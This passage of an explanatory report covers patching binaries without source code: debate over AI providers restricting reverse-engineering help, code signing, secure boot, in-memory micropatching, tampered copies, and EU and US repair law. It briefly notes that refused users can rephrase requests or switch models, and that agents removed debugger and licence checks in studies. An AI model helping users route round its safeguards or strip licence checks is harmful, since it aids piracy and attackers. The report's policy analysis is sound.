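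Six or seven months should be enough to install a fix that already exists, since organisations take a median of 43 days to do so. That may be too little time to find a flaw, write and test a patch, and install it on a hospital scanner or an engine controller. For an abandoned router, the extra time helps only if someone other than the maker repairs it.

To make their case, supporters of restriction would need to show how many serious flaws people repaired before an unrestricted model could find them. They would also need evidence that restrictions stopped or delayed attackers who couldn't use another model. Providers are best placed to supply some of this evidence, since they can see which accounts they block and what those accounts were trying to do.

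### Who bears the cost?

O'Shei welcomes the head start but argues that it mainly protects companies that can afford the necessary contracts. Independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on have no such budgets and still have to deal with everything automated tools find.

Under the current terms, small defenders are eligible for help, but they have to know about it, apply and accept monitoring. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* states that independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, and Daybreak also accepts individuals. Both companies offer credits to defenders, and Anthropic now scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up.

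People who patch binaries without the source may fit these programmes less well. A free scan of an open-source library helps them only if their device contains that library. A technician maintaining an old hospital scanner may have no security job or published research to list on an application. How often providers reject such applicants is unknown.

Opponents of restriction also argue that it achieves little because attackers can soon download a similar model. This argument is in tension with their concern for small defenders, who can download the same model, since a model good enough for an attack might seem good enough for a repair.

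The two claims can both be true because attackers can choose their targets. If a model succeeds on one program in a hundred, an attacker who tries it on several hundred will probably succeed on a few, while a defender who has to fix one particular program will almost certainly fail. A weak open-weight model can therefore be more useful for attack than for repair. But being able to choose targets would also help an attacker gain a great deal from unrestricted access to Astra, so this advantage doesn't settle the argument in the opponents' favour.

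The opponents would need to show how many repairs the restrictions prevented or seriously delayed. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a refused user might rephrase the request, get approval or finish the job with another model. A useful study would have defenders patch real binaries under ordinary safeguards, with vetted access and with an open-weight model. It would measure how many working patches they produced and how long they took. It would also need to measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker.

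Providers could hinder defenders less, without waiting for such a study, by making their safeguards more precise. For example, they could let ordinary users reproduce a crash in a program running on an isolated machine, while still refusing to turn the crash into an exploit. Some attackers would benefit too, but they can already get Sol to do most of the reverse engineering that Astra refuses.

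## Installing, sharing and misusing modified binaries

A patch that passes its tests still has to be installed on the device, run there and survive the next official update. Protections against tampering often interfere, because a repair changes the vendor's file just as an attack does.

### Signatures and secure boot

Many vendors sign their programs. The vendor runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and uses a private key to compute a signature from that fingerprint. Anyone can then check the file with the matching public key:

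valid = Verify(public key, signature, Hash(file))

The length-check repair described in the section on machine code changed one byte, from 7E to 76. Even this small change gives the file a different fingerprint, so the vendor's original signature is no longer valid. Only someone with the vendor's private key can sign the patched file in the vendor's name.

Windows runs many ordinary programs without a valid signature, sometimes after a warning, but normally won't load an unsigned driver. An iPhone runs only apps whose signatures Apple accepts.

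Secure boot makes the same kind of check when a device starts. The first code to run is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, along with a public key or its fingerprint. That code checks the signature of the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. On some routers and controllers, the check covers the whole firmware image, so even a one-byte repair may stop the device from starting. Owners of most PCs can add their own key and sign the repaired software with it. Makers of embedded devices often don't offer this option, in which case customers can't install a patch without the maker's help.

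### Self-checks, certification and official updates

Firmware often includes a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage. Calculating it requires no secret, so anyone who rebuilds the firmware can update it. Other self-checks, like those in SRE-Bench's protected programs, are harder to satisfy and can stop a repaired program from working.

Certification can rule out a patch that works. Approval for the software in an aircraft, a vehicle or a medical device normally applies to a particular version, so a hospital that patches its scanner might have to stop using it on patients until somebody has assessed the change.

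An official update usually replaces whole files, which removes the owner's patch. Unless the update fixes the same flaw, the flaw comes back without warning. Some updaters send only the differences between two versions, and they fail if the installed file has been changed. The owner should therefore keep the original file, a record of the patch and the input that triggers the flaw. After each update, the owner can replay that input and, if the flaw is back, adapt the patch to the new version.

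### Patching in memory

A separate program can avoid some of these problems by leaving the file on disk unchanged and patching the instructions in memory after the operating system loads them. Kolsek's company, 0patch, has sold such fixes for years.

Before writing a fix, 0patch's analysts need to know exactly where the flaw comes from. According to eShard, which sells them an analysis tool, they record a program's execution so they can step backwards through it, and they trace how data moves. 0patch says the resulting fix averages just a few machine instructions.

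0patch's *What happens to the system after a micropatch is installed* describes how the company delivers micropatches. The 0patch Agent, a program on the customer's computer, downloads micropatches from the company's server and stores them. Each micropatch is made for an exact version of a module (a program file or library). Whenever a program loads a module, the agent looks for matching micropatches and applies them in memory before any of the module's code runs. If the computer never loads that module, the micropatch has no effect.

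Since the change exists only in memory, the agent has to reapply it each time the program starts. 0patch's *Why is the same patch being repeatedly applied to the same application* gives the example of web browsers that run every tab as a separate process, where each process needs its own patch. The agent can also patch a running program without a restart, and can remove the patch later.

The file's signature stays valid, and the vendor's updates install normally. After an update, the module no longer matches the version the micropatch was made for, so the micropatch stops applying. This is convenient if the vendor has fixed the flaw, but otherwise the customer is exposed until 0patch issues a new micropatch.

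The main commercial argument for micropatches is that they need less testing. Zerocopter's *How can 0patch create a micropatch so much faster* points out that a program rebuilt after a month of other work differs from the previous release in many places, so the vendor has to test all of it. 0patch also promises that its micropatches introduce no functional changes, but this can't be strictly true, because a fix that rejects an overlong name changes how the program handles that name. A mistake in the fix could also reject valid names. 0patch's *Better security patches* notes that being able to withdraw a micropatch at once makes it easier to test in production. Quick withdrawal also limits the damage from such a mistake.

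Customers have to trust the supplier a great deal, because the agent can rewrite the code of other programs. Anyone who gained control of the supplier's server and signing keys might be able to do the same on every customer's machine. Okta's *A Peek at 0patch* (2016) warns that patching a running program can also add functions that benefit an attacker.

In-memory patching also needs some preparation. On Linux, Libpulp can patch a library in a running program only if the program has loaded Libpulp's support library, according to its Debian manual page. Owners usually can't install patching software on a router or an engine controller, so the method works best on ordinary computers and servers.

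### Licence checks and tampered copies

A licence check determines whether a program continues running, and an edit to the binary can change the outcome. Strzaliński got unlimited lives in River Raid with the same kind of edit. The agents that removed debugger checks in Nishizaka and colleagues' study could probably also have removed a simple licence check. Even licence servers barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's scores on SRE-Bench, though those tasks didn't require a working pirated copy.

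It is hard to know how many people use agents for piracy, because they have little reason to report it and an altered file usually doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the change.

An attacker can also add hostile code to a program and leave everything else working, so the victim notices nothing. In 2015, attackers spread altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, through Chinese file-sharing sites. Apps built with these copies contained hidden code, and some reached Apple's App Store. The attackers did this without language models. An agent mainly reduces the skill and time needed, especially when the attacker doesn't have the program's source code.

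Tampered copies make it harder for people to share legitimate repairs. Someone who posts patched router firmware on a forum is asking strangers to install a file that fails the vendor's signature check, as an attacker would.

### Checking a modified file

The person who made the patch can sign the modified file with their own key. A recipient who trusts that key then knows where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is safe. The PDF of the US rules on bypassing software locks (Federal Register, 2024) carries a similar signature, which the Government Publishing Office uses to attest that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated". The signature doesn't guarantee that the original document was correct.

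Even code signed by its vendor can be hostile. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had added a back door to an update for SolarWinds' network management software before the company signed it. Thousands of customers installed the update, which had a valid signature.

For a small repair, it is safer to share the change than the whole file. A reproducible patch gives the fingerprint of the original file, the bytes to replace and the fingerprint of the result. For the length check, the middle part would be a single line saying that the byte at 0x401139 changes from 7E to 76. The recipient then does the following:

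1. Gets the original file from the vendor and checks the vendor's signature.
2. Applies the listed change.
3. Compares the fingerprint of the result with the published one.

If the fingerprints match, the recipient has the file the patch's author intended and knows that only one byte differs from the vendor's version. A disassembler shows what that byte does. The recipient doesn't have to trust the website that hosted the patch, and can give the list to an agent or a human expert for a second opinion.

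A recompiled function is harder to check this way because hundreds of instructions may differ. Its author would also have to publish the C code and the exact compiler version and settings, so that others could compile it and get the same bytes. Attackers can use either kind of patch to find the flaw, as they can with a vendor's update.

### Decompiling to correct errors in the EU

Under the EU's Software Directive, only the copyright holder may copy, translate or alter a program, with exceptions for lawful users. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021, case C-13/20), the Court of Justice of the EU decided that one of these exceptions covers decompiling a program to repair it.

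SELOR, the Belgian government's recruitment office, used applications built by Top System. In 2008 some of them had operating problems, and the two sides couldn't agree on a solution. SELOR decompiled part of Top System's software and disabled a defective function. Top System sued in 2009, arguing that the directive allows decompiling without permission only for interoperability, which means making separate programs work together.

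The Court disagreed. Decompiling involves copying and translating a program, but the directive lets a lawful purchaser do both when this is necessary to use the program as intended, "including for error correction". Correcting an error can mean switching off the faulty function, as SELOR did. The judgment interprets the original 1991 directive, which a codified version replaced in 2009.

The Court attached several conditions:

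- The error must be a defect that makes the program malfunction and affects its intended use.
- Decompiling must be necessary. It isn't if the purchaser already has lawful access to the source code.
- A contract can't rule out error correction altogether, but it can regulate how it happens, for example by leaving repairs to the vendor.
- The purchaser may use the decompiled code only to correct errors, and may not distribute it to the public without permission.

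It is less clear how the first condition applies to security flaws. SELOR's problem disrupted its work, while a buffer overflow can remain in a router for years without causing any disruption. An owner could argue that a router isn't working as intended if strangers can take it over. This is probably a good argument, but the Court didn't have to consider it.

The third condition matters most while a vendor still supports its product. A customer whose contract leaves repairs to the vendor may have to wait for the vendor's fix. Once the vendor has abandoned the product, that contract term is a much weaker reason to forbid a repair.

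The fourth condition favours small patches. A micropatch of a few new instructions contains hardly any of the vendor's code, whereas a recompiled function is largely a translation of it. Uploading decompiled code to an AI company creates another copy, and the court didn't decide whether the repair makes that copy necessary. Owners can avoid this question by running an open-weight model locally.

### Software locks and repair in the US

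Section 1201 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for instance by decrypting the work. Reading firmware that has no such protection doesn't break this rule, but decrypting protected firmware does unless an exception applies.

Three permanent exceptions are relevant to binary patching. The first permits reverse engineering for interoperability. The second covers security testing, including correcting a flaw, if the computer's owner or operator agrees and the work breaks no other law. The third covers authorised government security work, including work by contractors.

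Every three years, the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions for uses that don't infringe copyright. Those in force since October 2024 include the following:

| What the software runs | What the exemption permits | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, boats and farm vehicles | Diagnosis, repair and lawful modification | Excludes programs that come through a separate subscription |
| Consumer devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | For game consoles, covers only the optical drive |
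| Commercial food preparation equipment | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | Covers only retail-level equipment |
| Medical devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | Opponents are contesting its renewal |
| Routers and other network devices | Running other lawfully obtained software, or removing software | Doesn't mention repair, though a home router may count as a consumer device |
| Lawfully acquired devices, or computers whose owner or operator agrees | Good-faith security research, including correcting a flaw | Requires an environment designed to avoid harm |

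For most of these devices, the Federal Register defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, or to later ones authorised for it. Fixing a flaw that was there from the start doesn't fit this definition neatly, although a buffer overflow isn't part of any specification. The research exemption explicitly mentions correcting flaws, but it covers only work done solely for research, so it may not cover a permanent repair to a machine in daily use.

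In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to extend the repair exemption to industrial devices, according to IP Update. A factory that needs to bypass a lock to patch a controller would therefore have to rely on the exceptions for security work.

The current exemptions last until October 2027. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed renewing all but one of them until October 2030 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It will consider the remaining exemption, for medical device repair, again from the beginning, taking evidence from opponents until 22 February 2027 and replies until 22 March. In the previous round, opponents argued that this exemption undermined the Food and Drug Administration's standards for maintaining equipment used in patient care. The Office replied that its review concerns copyright and that an exemption does not excuse anyone from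 following other laws.

The temporary exemptions protect a person who gets past a lock but not a company that sells the tool for doing it. A separate rule forbids supplying technology that is mainly designed, useful or marketed for circumvention. An owner may therefore have the right to repair a device but no lawful way to buy the necessary tool. A coding agent could reduce this obstacle by writing the tool on the owner's machine. The statute doesn't mention that situation, but a general coding agent has so many other uses that it probably wouldn't count as circumvention technology unless its developer marketed it for that purpose.

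One exemption allows owners to remove a kind of licence check. If a publisher shuts down the server that a game contacts to confirm that the copy is genuine, players may modify their lawfully acquired copies to keep playing on their own machines. The exemption does not protect people who remove a check to avoid paying for the game, even though their edit may be identical.

An exemption from section 1201 doesn't override licence terms, and US courts have enforced terms that forbid reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a company that had broken such a term by studying a competitor's product. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), another appeals court enforced Blizzard's licence against programmers who had built a substitute for its online game service. Both cases involved rival products, not security repairs, so a court might treat someone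 fixing an abandoned device more leniently. But US law has no clear equivalent of the EU rule that a contract can't forbid error correction altogether.

### Vendors' duty to supply updates

Owners would need fewer patches of their own if vendors had to keep fixing the products they sell. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduces this duty for most hardware and software products. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

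The reporting rules apply when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes that reporting a flaw doesn't strictly oblige the manufacturer to fix it, although regulators and customers who know about the flaw will press the company to do so.

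From December 2027, manufacturers may not put a product with known exploitable flaws on the market. They will have to track its components, which should help with the old library copies that many devices contain. They will also have to fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

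These duties will do little for equipment already in use. Products sold before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the act only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The reporting rules, however, also apply to older products, even after support has ended. The maker of an abandoned router may therefore have to tell the authorities that attackers are exploiting it, but nobody has to repair it.

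Newer equipment can also remain in use after its support ends. If a factory buys a controller in 2028 with five years of updates and uses it for 20 years, it will have no guaranteed fixes for the last 15. Medical devices, road vehicles and certified aviation equipment mostly fall outside the act because they have their own EU rules, so it won't help the owner of a hospital scanner or a truck engine controller.

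Under the act, a business that substantially modifies a product and then sells it can also take on a manufacturer's duties. This rule mainly concerns companies that resell repaired equipment, since owners who patch a router for their own use aren't selling it. The Commission's non-binding guidance explains what counts as a substantial modification.
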